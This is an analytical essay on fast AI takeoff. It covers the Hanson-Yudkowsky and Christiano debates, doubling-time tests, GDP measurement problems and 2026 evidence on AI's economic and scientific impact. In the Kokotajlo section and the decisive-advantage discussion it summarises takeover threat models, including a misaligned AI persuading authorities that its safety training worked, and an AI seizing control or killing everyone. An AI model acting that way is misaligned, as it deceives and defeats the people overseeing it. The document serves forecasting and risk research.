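# Fast AI takeoff: judging whether the first AGI would bring sudden explosive growth and a decisive advantage

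## What the fast takeoff picture says and where it comes from

Fast takeoff is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world comparatively little until someone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Economic growth would then jump to an unprecedented rate, and the first builder would gain enough power to dominate everyone else. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the hypothesis in roughly these terms in 2018 while arguing against it.

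Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Pre-AGI systems are the AI systems people use before AGI exists, including today's chatbots and coding agents.

People often confuse two speeds when they talk about takeoff. Capability takeoff is how fast AI's abilities improve, and impact takeoff is how fast its effects on the world grow. One can be much faster than the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and leading proponent of fast takeoff, gave vaccines as an example in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day has become much more capable, but few people get vaccinated any sooner, because testing and approval take up nearly all the time. A laboratory could also keep a much stronger system to itself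 for months, and outsiders would see no effect until it acted.

### The idea before 2018

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make." Today "intelligence explosion" refers to any AI progress that speeds up because AI does the research that improves AI.

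Good's argument includes no timescale. Each generation of machines might take an hour or ten years to design the next, and the work might get harder with each generation. Someone can accept every step of the argument and still expect a gradual transition, as Christiano later did.

Speed became the main issue in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it for weeks in blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate the two held in 2011. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

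Yudkowsky argued that people have improved their tools and sciences enormously, but the brain doing the improving has stayed the same. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms has no such fixed part. He compared this to investing. Someone who holds a bond and spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so total earnings grow linearly, *y = mt*. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest earns more each year, so total earnings grow exponentially, *dy/dt = my*. Human progress is already roughly exponential with a fixed brain, so Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own intelligence should produce something far more extreme. He expected the process either to die out, because improvements stop yielding further improvements, or to accelerate explosively. He thought it very unlikely that diminishing returns would be exactly strong enough to hold it to a pace people would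 find comfortable. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team whose system becomes able to reprogram itself.

Hanson thought the mathematics was too selective. He replied that dozens of factors in an economy speed each other up, yet the total usually grows at a steady exponential rate. A formula that includes only two of them and leaves out everything that slows them down will run to infinity. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system years before anyone else, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without displacing anybody. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users. That is a fair objection to the basement scenario, but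 Engelbart's tools only assisted human researchers, while Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system that takes over their work.

Hanson expected growth to jump. He counted three earlier jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and thought another could follow. But he disagreed that it would happen in one place. The first farmers and the first industrial regions gained an edge, but neighbours copied them and trading partners shared in the gains. So the two men agreed to debate in 2011 whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had.

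They also talked past each other about time. Hanson took Yudkowsky to be predicting that a single AI would go from unimportant to able to conquer the world in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that it might take years to push an AI to the critical point, and that a foom lasting two years would "still carry the weight of the argument." His argument required the AI to rise too quickly for rivals to match, but not necessarily within a week.

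The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the current vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined takeoff as the period between a machine matching an ordinary adult's intellectual ability and reaching strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellectual power of humanity. He sorted takeoffs by their length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable.

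The reasoning rests on a schematic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom gives an example in which human engineers supply a constant effort *c* and the system's ability *I* doubles every eighteen months. Constant effort can produce that pattern only if recalcitrance falls as ability rises, so he sets recalcitrance to 1/*I*, which gives *dI/dt = cI*. If the AI adds its own ability to the effort, the equation becomes *dI/dt = (c + I)I*. Once the AI contributes as much as the engineers do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. At 18 months the formula gives infinite ability, though a real system would run into some physical limit.

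The predicted growth depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, the same feedback produces only ordinary exponential growth, which may be fast or slow. Bostrom offered these curves as illustrations and conceded that nobody knew the true shape.

He also argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination." How much technology that takes depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. If takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts, but if it lasts decades, many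 projects will go through it at the same time and probably none will get far ahead. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another instalment of the reading group, Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without them.

### Christiano's 2018 description

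By then the sceptical side needed a new advocate, because Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the "gradualist torch" had passed to Christiano.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), a post of 24 February on the blog The Sideways View, shifted the argument to what happens before superintelligent AI exists. Christiano wrote that the two sides disagree about this period but largely agree about what follows. In the fast scenario he sketched, weaker AI systems "may have significant impacts", but these are nothing compared with those of the "real" AGI. Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage, and growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% a year without stopping at 30%. The description ends with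 "And so on", so it is a sketch of a family of views rather than a strict definition.

The first of these statements is weaker than many retellings suggest, because Christiano did not say that fast takeoff requires pre-AGI systems to be trivial. They could create large companies and change how millions of people work, and the fast takeoff picture would still hold as long as AGI then had a far larger impact. The earlier impact is "modest" only in comparison with AGI's.

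The growth figures are easier to grasp as doubling times for world output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30%, it doubles in a little over two and a half years. At 3000%, it doubles in between ten and eleven weeks, and the economy is 31 times as large after a year. "Without stopping at 30%" means that the world spends no appreciable time in the middle range, where growth would be far outside modern experience but still slow enough for people to watch it happen and react.

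In Christiano's slow alternative, pre-AGI systems transform the world first, with effects almost as large as those of AGI itself. Growth passes through intermediate rates, and his proposed test is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. AGI then arrives in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". The first builder might still gain a decisive advantage, but its rivals would also have very powerful AI. Christiano expected a slow takeoff mainly because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually comes first.

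"Slow" is a poor name for it. Christiano thought the whole process might take only a few years, which Bostrom would have classed as moderate. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's discussion of the researcher Tom Davidson's takeoff model, makes the same complaint. Alexander points out that a continuous slope can still be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, which many people would call very fast.

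Christiano went further and said that slower takeoff means a larger impact, sooner. This is true if the date of superintelligence is held fixed and the question is how much has already happened by then. Yudkowsky objected that the date is not fixed, since people who expect slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so the large effects they predict may come at a later date than the ones he predicts. Both points are correct, but "sooner" has to mean sooner relative to superintelligence, not an earlier calendar date.

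Yudkowsky's other objection, that the sketch did not describe his own view, matters more for anyone using it. He told Christiano that he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a misaligned AI suddenly killed everyone, with "never a point with 3000%/year." Christiano had combined features that fast takeoff proponents do not all share, so evidence against one of them may not count against a particular proponent's view.

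### The three claims

The fast takeoff picture can be split into three claims. The *prior-impact claim* is that pre-AGI systems change the world little compared with AGI. The *growth claim* is that after AGI, growth in world output jumps from ordinary rates to explosive ones, with no sustained period of intermediate growth. The *advantage claim* is that whoever builds AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage.

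People hold these claims in different combinations. Yudkowsky accepts the prior-impact claim and rejects the growth claim. He expects an overwhelming advantage, but thinks the AI would hold it and its builders would die with everyone else. Hanson expected a jump in growth but doubted that any single builder would dominate. Someone could also reject the first two claims and still think that a lead of some months would be enough to take control in a world already changing very fast. The full fast takeoff picture requires all three claims to be true, so it is at most as probable as the least probable of them.

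Takeoff speed matters for catastrophic risk because it determines how much evidence and time people will have before dangerous systems arrive. If the fast picture is right, the months before AGI would look fairly ordinary. Governments would have had little to react to, no smaller accident would have shown how large ones happen, and safety methods would have to work the first time, in the hands of whichever group got there first. Bostrom concluded that in a fast takeoff humanity's fate depends on preparations already in place. In Christiano's alternative, there are warnings and researchers can try their methods on systems that are already powerful, but they have only a few years to do so, and a safe AI may have to compete with unsafe ones that others have deployed. Christiano regarded neither case as strictly easier. In *The first type of transformative AI?*, the research organisation Forethought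 did not find very compelling the argument that people should plan for the fast case even if it is unlikely, because few others would be paying attention in that world and a small effort would achieve more. Forethought's doubts were partly based on how close today's systems already seem to the kinds that could power important transformations.

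## Turning the picture into claims that can be checked

Output that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. The doubling times given earlier for 3%, 30% and 3000% growth come from this formula. By the same formula, output must grow by an average of 19% a year to double in four years, and by 100% to double in one year.

Christiano's test compares these last two cases. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. The test is appealing in large part because nobody has to decide which system counts as AGI to apply it. It tests the growth claim most directly, but Christiano also treated output as an indicator of AI's other effects, including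 military ones.

### Where the line falls

It is easy to assume that anything on the fast side of the line happens overnight. A simple model shows otherwise (the calculation is original, not Christiano's). Suppose that the continuous growth rate, which is the rate at which the logarithm of output rises, itself grows exponentially at rate *k*. Call its value *r* at the moment the first one-year doubling begins. Over the following year, the logarithm of output rises by (*r*/*k*)(e^k − 1), and this must equal ln 2 because output doubles. Over the four years before that moment, it rose by (*r*/*k*)(1 − e^(−4k)). Takeoff is slow if this earlier rise was also at least ln 2. So 1 − e^(−4k) has to be at least as large as e^k − 1, which rearranges to:

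e^k + e^(−4k) ≤ 2

The boundary depends only on *k*, not on *r*. It is at a *k* of about 0.66, which means that the growth rate doubles every 12.7 months. In a world exactly on the boundary, output grows by 5%, 10%, 21% and 43% in four successive years, and then by 100% in the fifth. Growth in this "four-year doubling" is much more concentrated in the last two years than it would be with steady 19% annual growth.

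| Growth rate doubles every | Result of the test | Climb from 3% to 3000% growth | Time between 20% and 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Slow | 13.7 years | 21 months |
| 12.7 months | Boundary | 7.2 years | 11 months |
| 6 months | Fast | 3.4 years | 5 months |
| 1 month | Fast | 7 months | 27 days |

A takeoff can therefore be fast by this test and still last for years. A takeoff of seven months and one of three and a half years both count as fast, although governments could do a good deal in the longer one that they could not do in the shorter.

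The exact position of the line depends on the model. In another model Christiano has used, AI and people produce the same kinds of things, and total output is the sum of the two. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to the human level. Together with ordinary growth in human output, this slightly more than doubled the total, so takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about half as much as people. Total output has risen by only about two-thirds over the four years before that, so takeoff is fast.

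So a modest difference in pace can change the result. Christiano first put the probability of fast takeoff in this sense at about 30%, and later at 40% to 50%, but nearly all of that was for worlds close to the boundary. He therefore thought a sudden leap was much less likely than either figure.

### Historical precedents

Christiano intended the threshold to be faster than historical precedent, though he thought it was probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks for precedents in estimates of world output going back to prehistory. The research group looked for any period in which output doubled in *n* years before it had ever doubled in 4*n* years or fewer.

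AI Impacts found one clear case and one probable one. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Records for that period are sparse, so AI Impacts had to extrapolate. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double, which suggests a doubling time of around 45,000 years.

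The three centuries after 1300 came close. Output doubled in that time, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output also fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

By Christiano's test, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, because although growth sped up enormously, slower doublings had come first. The two cases that qualify as fast are adjacent parts of a single transition, the spread of farming, and they rest on reconstructed figures that are often thousands of years apart. They show that a fast takeoff would have some precedent, but they are far too little evidence for a useful base rate, particularly since the doublings took millennia.

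### Losing control before output moves

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts search, later argued that world output is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both faster growth and this loss of control, each after its own delay, and the abilities that cause one may differ from those that cause the other. He therefore saw no good reason to expect the two to arrive together.

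He gave several ways in which people could lose control to AI before economic growth accelerated. Winning a political struggle or a war might take fewer skills than speeding up the whole economy. It might also take fewer copies of the AI. One that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford it as an adviser. Conquest can also be faster, since companies need years to test products and build factories, and Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI might not need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, because its position would then improve with time. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that little of its value showed up in economic output.

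Kokotajlo described two scenarios in which the doubling test could mislead badly. In the first, useful AI products take years to spread after they are invented. Everyone can see AI advancing, smaller failures give warning, and many groups have powerful systems, which is most of what people hope for from a slow takeoff. But AI research speeds up sharply before the earlier products have spread, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test. In the second, a government and a technology company pool their computers and suddenly produce an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, and people lose control almost at once. The takeoff still counts as slow, because the AGI is too expensive to transform the economy quickly and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

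Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output still looked much as it had for centuries. Christiano replied that growth in the leading countries was already unusual by then. For example, the population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, compared with 0.09% and 0.18% for the world. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country would be a better measure than world output, and said the example supported his case less than he had thought.

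That exchange suggests watching the leading economies as well as the world, which is easy to do but does not settle the argument. Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products take much less time to develop than most past products. Companies could therefore deploy a system widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. Kokotajlo was not convinced, but he acknowledged that his own arguments were not conclusive. His arguments show that control *could* be lost before growth speeds up, but not how likely this is.

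The choice of measure also affects people's forecasts. Kokotajlo put the probability of fast takeoff at about 70% in the intuitive sense, but about 85% by the doubling test. He preferred to define a slow takeoff by whether, before the point of no return, smaller failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, many projects are near the front, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what matters for safety, but observers could easily disagree about whether they hold.

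### What output figures leave out

Even if AI reached the whole economy without delay, measured output might not show the effect clearly. Statisticians add up apples, software and haircuts by weighting each by its price. When technology makes something abundant, its price usually falls, and so does its weight.

*What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (Wentworth, 2021) gives an example with two goods. An economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, each priced at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to ten cents, and brass production rises to fifteen units, while apples stay the same. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones. The physical change is the same either way, but only the increase measured at old prices would count as a one-year doubling.

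Official US statistics have used chaining since 1996. This method calculates growth from each period to the next as the geometric mean of growth at the earlier and later prices, then links the results. In the brass example, this gives growth by a factor of 2.02, just above the threshold. Wentworth argues that long-run growth looks similar under chaining, because goods lose their weight as they become cheap, and output mostly tracks whatever technology has changed least. On this view, smooth growth through the age of electronics is very weak evidence that AI progress will be smooth.

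Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100. If AI makes half of it ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50. The further thousandfold improvement lowers the total by only about a tenth.

Something similar is already happening with AI computing. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes work by the economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who estimate that spending on AI computing is roughly $250 billion a year. US computing capacity for AI, measured in equivalents of one standard chip, has been growing by more than 200% a year, much faster than spending.

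Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks measured growth has a more basic problem than the choice of prices. Growth in real output is the average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending, so a good with 1% of spending adds about two percentage points if its quantity triples. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, growing at 5% a year. Someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows at 1% a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music too, but the economy appears to have slowed down. If AI invents many new goods whose supply grows slowly, measured growth could fall in the same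 way even while AI's abilities and the supply of every older good grow explosively.

Using the prices of a fixed year does not solve this. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would be astronomical, but the economy would not have been transformed in any important way. Trammell suggests choosing a measure that fits the question, such as energy use for how quickly civilisation is consuming its available resources. He tentatively grants that real output might be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending roughly follows their attention.

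That concession helps Christiano more than it might seem to. He proposed the test to capture his claim that AGI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and people were reacting to them. Output may be a bad measure of prosperity across different possible futures and still be a fairly good sign of whether that has happened. But because of the measurement problem, measured output might never double within a year, and then the test would be inconclusive however powerful AI became.

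### Yudkowsky's objection and the case for output

The test is hard to apply to Yudkowsky's view for a different reason. He expects growth to stay ordinary until everyone dies, so the one-year doubling might appear only in what *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls GDP "as measured by AIs, after humans have been wiped out." He said he would accept the test if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, and he was confident that no four-year doubling would come before that. This puts him firmly on the fast side, though he rejects the growth figure that Christiano used to describe it.

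Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth before AGI mainly because of regulation. He thinks it holds back housing, medicine and transport more than a shortage of clever designs does, and that earlier AI systems will not remove it. An AI that can build what it likes without permission escapes those limits all at once. Christiano answered that there is plenty to build, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres, and that it would be surprising if every country refused to allow it. They disagree about politics as much as about AI, and data on economic output can help test their claims.

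Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet. Christiano proposed betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound after a pandemic, but agreed that 10% growth clearly caused by widespread AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. Christiano then pointed out that Yudkowsky could not collect on these terms until the world ended.

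Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used the same number for a different purpose. In a podcast interview in February 2025, reported by Futurism, he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10 percent." The best argument for keeping output as a measure is that an AI company can choose which test results to publish and what to call AGI, but it can do little to change the world's national accounts. Measuring output also tests claims about AI's importance against everything that slows it down, such as customers who don't want it and factories that nobody has built.

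Measuring capability would reveal some changes that measuring output would miss. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's account of his model, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Slow adoption does not affect this measure, because it depends on what AI could do. But someone has to decide what counts as a task and how much weight to give each one, and outsiders may not be able to examine the most advanced systems.

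Output is also a late indicator. On the boundary path in the model above, statisticians would publish the figures for the year of 21% growth when output was already growing at 43% and a one-year doubling was about to begin. The doubling test is useful for scoring forecasts afterwards, but its result would come too late to act on.

A year of 10% world growth driven by AI would count heavily against the view that AI will have little impact before AGI. Ordinary growth would count much less in that view's favour, because Yudkowsky's view predicts it, Kokotajlo's delays could produce it, and price weighting could hide a real change. Each of the three claims therefore needs to be checked against a separate observable.

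| Claim | How it can come apart from the others | What to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-impact claim: pre-AGI systems change the world little compared with AGI | It can hold while the growth claim fails. Little changes until an AI takes control, and explosive growth never appears in human statistics. | Whether AI pushes world growth to 10% a year before AGI. Since output lags, also AI's effects on research, politics and war. |
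| Growth claim: growth jumps from ordinary to explosive rates with no sustained period in between | It can hold while the prior-impact claim fails. Pre-AGI systems transform research and politics, but slow adoption holds output back until it jumps. | Whether a four-year doubling of world output ends before the first one-year doubling begins, with output in the leading countries and energy use as checks. |
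| Advantage claim: the first builder of AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage | It can hold while the growth claim fails. An AGI too expensive to transform the economy still wins political or military control, and output climbs gradually. | How many months later the next developer reaches the same ability, and whether the first can use that time to stop its rivals. |

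## Measuring how much AI has changed before AGI

AI has not pushed world growth close to 10% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, as Kurtenbach reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

So far, this fits the prior-impact claim. But the claim covers the whole period until AGI arrives, so figures from 2026 give only an interim result. Also, some other measures have changed much more than output has.

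### Output and productivity

It is hard to separate AI's effect on world output from other influences. The largest of these in 2026 was war in the Middle East, which pushed oil above $100 a barrel. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF thinks strong AI investment made up for that shock. Growth might have been noticeably lower without AI, but nobody can observe how much lower.

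US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September 2026, according to the latest official estimate, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months, which would amount to 4.3% if the same pace lasted a year. The annual rate varies widely from quarter to quarter. It was 2.2% in the previous quarter and only 0.2% at the end of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau first put the third quarter at 3.4%, and its revision of 0.9 percentage points is as large as many plausible effects of AI. The IMF expects US growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

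Productivity is a better guide than output to whether using AI helps, because output can also grow when more people work or companies buy more machines. Total factor productivity measures the growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a summary of the IMF's October outlook in the Chinese newspaper 中国证券报, reports that some studies find AI makes particular tasks much more efficient, but the effect in economy-wide data is still fairly limited.

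Even an important technology can have only a small effect on these statistics. US productivity growth rose by about 0.6 percentage points during the computer boom of the late 1990s, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's study of expert expectations. An effect of that size would not show up clearly in a year or two of data.

### Revenue, spending, jobs and use

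AI companies' revenue responds sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that this revenue was growing about tenfold a year. Google Cloud, a much older business that also sells ordinary computing, took in $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 82% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it leaves out free use and any benefit to customers beyond the price they pay. Adding up companies' revenues also counts some money several times. When a startup that sells an AI tool pays a model developer, which in turn pays a cloud company, all three report the money as revenue.

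The largest sums are going into data centres. The hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centres, plan to raise their capital spending by $500 billion over 2026 levels, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, in the first official estimate for the third quarter, US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, compared with 9.6% for software. This spending reflects what companies expect AI to earn, and those expectations could be wrong. The macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next recession, though their most common answer for its start date was 2029 or later.

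AI has not transformed employment. About 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work in 2025. For comparison, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimated that AI would eventually improve, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs worldwide, and said that some of this was already happening. Employment figures miss changes within jobs, and they also change for reasons other than AI, such as an ageing population.

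AI use is hard to measure. In 2025 a panel of experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 4% of US work hours that year and 8% in 2027, according to Manifold's prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*. This measure could count an hour in which someone asks a chatbot one question the same as an hour in which the chatbot does most of the work. It also misses AI agents that work unattended, because there is no human hour for them to assist, and this problem will grow as agents improve.

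### Growth from building AI and from using it

A data centre adds to output while people are building it, even if nobody ever uses it. A rough original calculation can separate this effect from the benefits of using AI. The contribution from building AI, as a fraction of output, is:

(rise in AI investment − rise in AI imports) / previous year's output

US output is roughly $32 trillion a year. If the hyperscalers spent their extra $500 billion on American goods and services within one year, at unchanged prices, they would add 1.6 percentage points (500/32,000) to US growth. But the United States imports many of its chips and servers, which count as other countries' output. If half the money went to imports, the contribution would be 0.8 points.

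Even that may be too high, because AI construction competes with other projects for workers and finance. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reported that data centres had crowded out home building, with residential investment falling at an annual rate of 3.3%. For the world, imports and exports cancel out, but the economy is much larger, so an extra $500 billion is about 0.4% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion.

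Only the rise in spending adds to growth. If companies spend the same amount the following year, the contribution falls to zero, even though they are still building at a record pace, and if they spend less, it turns negative. A slump in construction could therefore make AI look like a failure in the output figures even while its abilities were improving.

The contribution from using AI is approximately:

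labour's share of income × change in (share of hours assisted × gain per assisted hour)

Labour's share of income is about 60% in the model that Korinek and colleagues use. Suppose AI-assisted hours rise from 4% to 6% of the total in one year, which is halfway to the expert panel's figure for 2027. Suppose also that AI raises output in each assisted hour by 25%. Then AI adds 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.3 percentage points, to growth. If better models also raised the gain from 25% to 50% that year, AI would add 0.6 × (0.06 × 0.50 − 0.04 × 0.25), or 1.2 points.

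| Source of growth | Assumptions | Effect on US growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI | Spending rises by $500 billion, none of it on imports | 1.6 |
| Building AI | Spending rises by $500 billion, half of it on imports | 0.8 |
| Building AI | Spending stays at its new level | 0 |
| Using AI | Assisted hours rise from 4% to 6%, with a 25% gain in each | 0.3 |
| Using AI | The same, but the gain also rises to 50% | 1.2 |

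The estimates of what using AI adds are especially uncertain, because the gain per hour is an assumption and people may already use AI much more than the panel expected. Still, in the more cautious cases, building AI adds more than twice as much as using it. The prior-impact claim is mainly about what pre-AGI systems do once people have them, so a construction boom is weak evidence against it. Even in the IMF's optimistic scenario, where companies build more AI and productivity rises sooner than expected, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast.

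### Discoveries that output misses

Some of AI's effects have no price, so they barely show up in economic output. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looks for these effects in public records of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms. It plots the discoveries and checks whether they sped up around the start of 2026.

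Disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose sharply in 2026. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 by 5 August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. The data transfer tool cURL disclosed 36 by late June, compared with 9 in 2025. Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about two and a half times its 2025 rate. AI clearly contributed to some of this rise, since METR confirmed that AI had found at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL. But only 1.3% of Microsoft's carry any sign of AI involvement, and part of the rise may come from people spending more on the search. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while disclosures rose 45%.

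Mathematics is harder to judge. Researchers submitted 377 combinatorics papers to the field's main online archive in January 2026 and 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that papers across several fields did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before. Output per author had grown since late 2022, mostly because teams had become larger. METR also checked lists of well-known open problems and found three that people had solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing question about when polynomial functions can be reversed. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

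Stronger evidence came that autumn. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered a million dollars for each. By August 2026 mathematicians had solved one of them. In September OpenAI released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of a third, the Riemann hypothesis about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had worked with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to Anthropic, an employee who is not a mathematician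 had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model.

These results are evidence against any version of the prior-impact claim in which pre-AGI systems achieve nothing remarkable. They do not refute the comparative version, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not add industrial or military capacity. They also show that AI can transform a field without visibly changing growth.

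METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, which matter more for takeoff because better algorithms can produce better AI. The chess program Stockfish is still gaining about 50 rating points a year. AI contributed five improvements to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but they made up a fairly small share of the total progress. This is puzzling because Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence that AI itself has been improving faster on three of four measures of ability. One possible explanation METR gives is secrecy, since companies have good reason to hide algorithms that give them an advantage. Public records therefore cannot show how much AI is speeding up research inside these companies.

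### Explaining the gap

The fast takeoff view predicts that just before AGI, AI systems will have impressive abilities while economic growth remains ordinary. Christiano expected earlier systems to transform the world before AGI. If AGI arrived in the next year or two, they would have little time to do so, and the prior-impact claim would probably turn out to be true.

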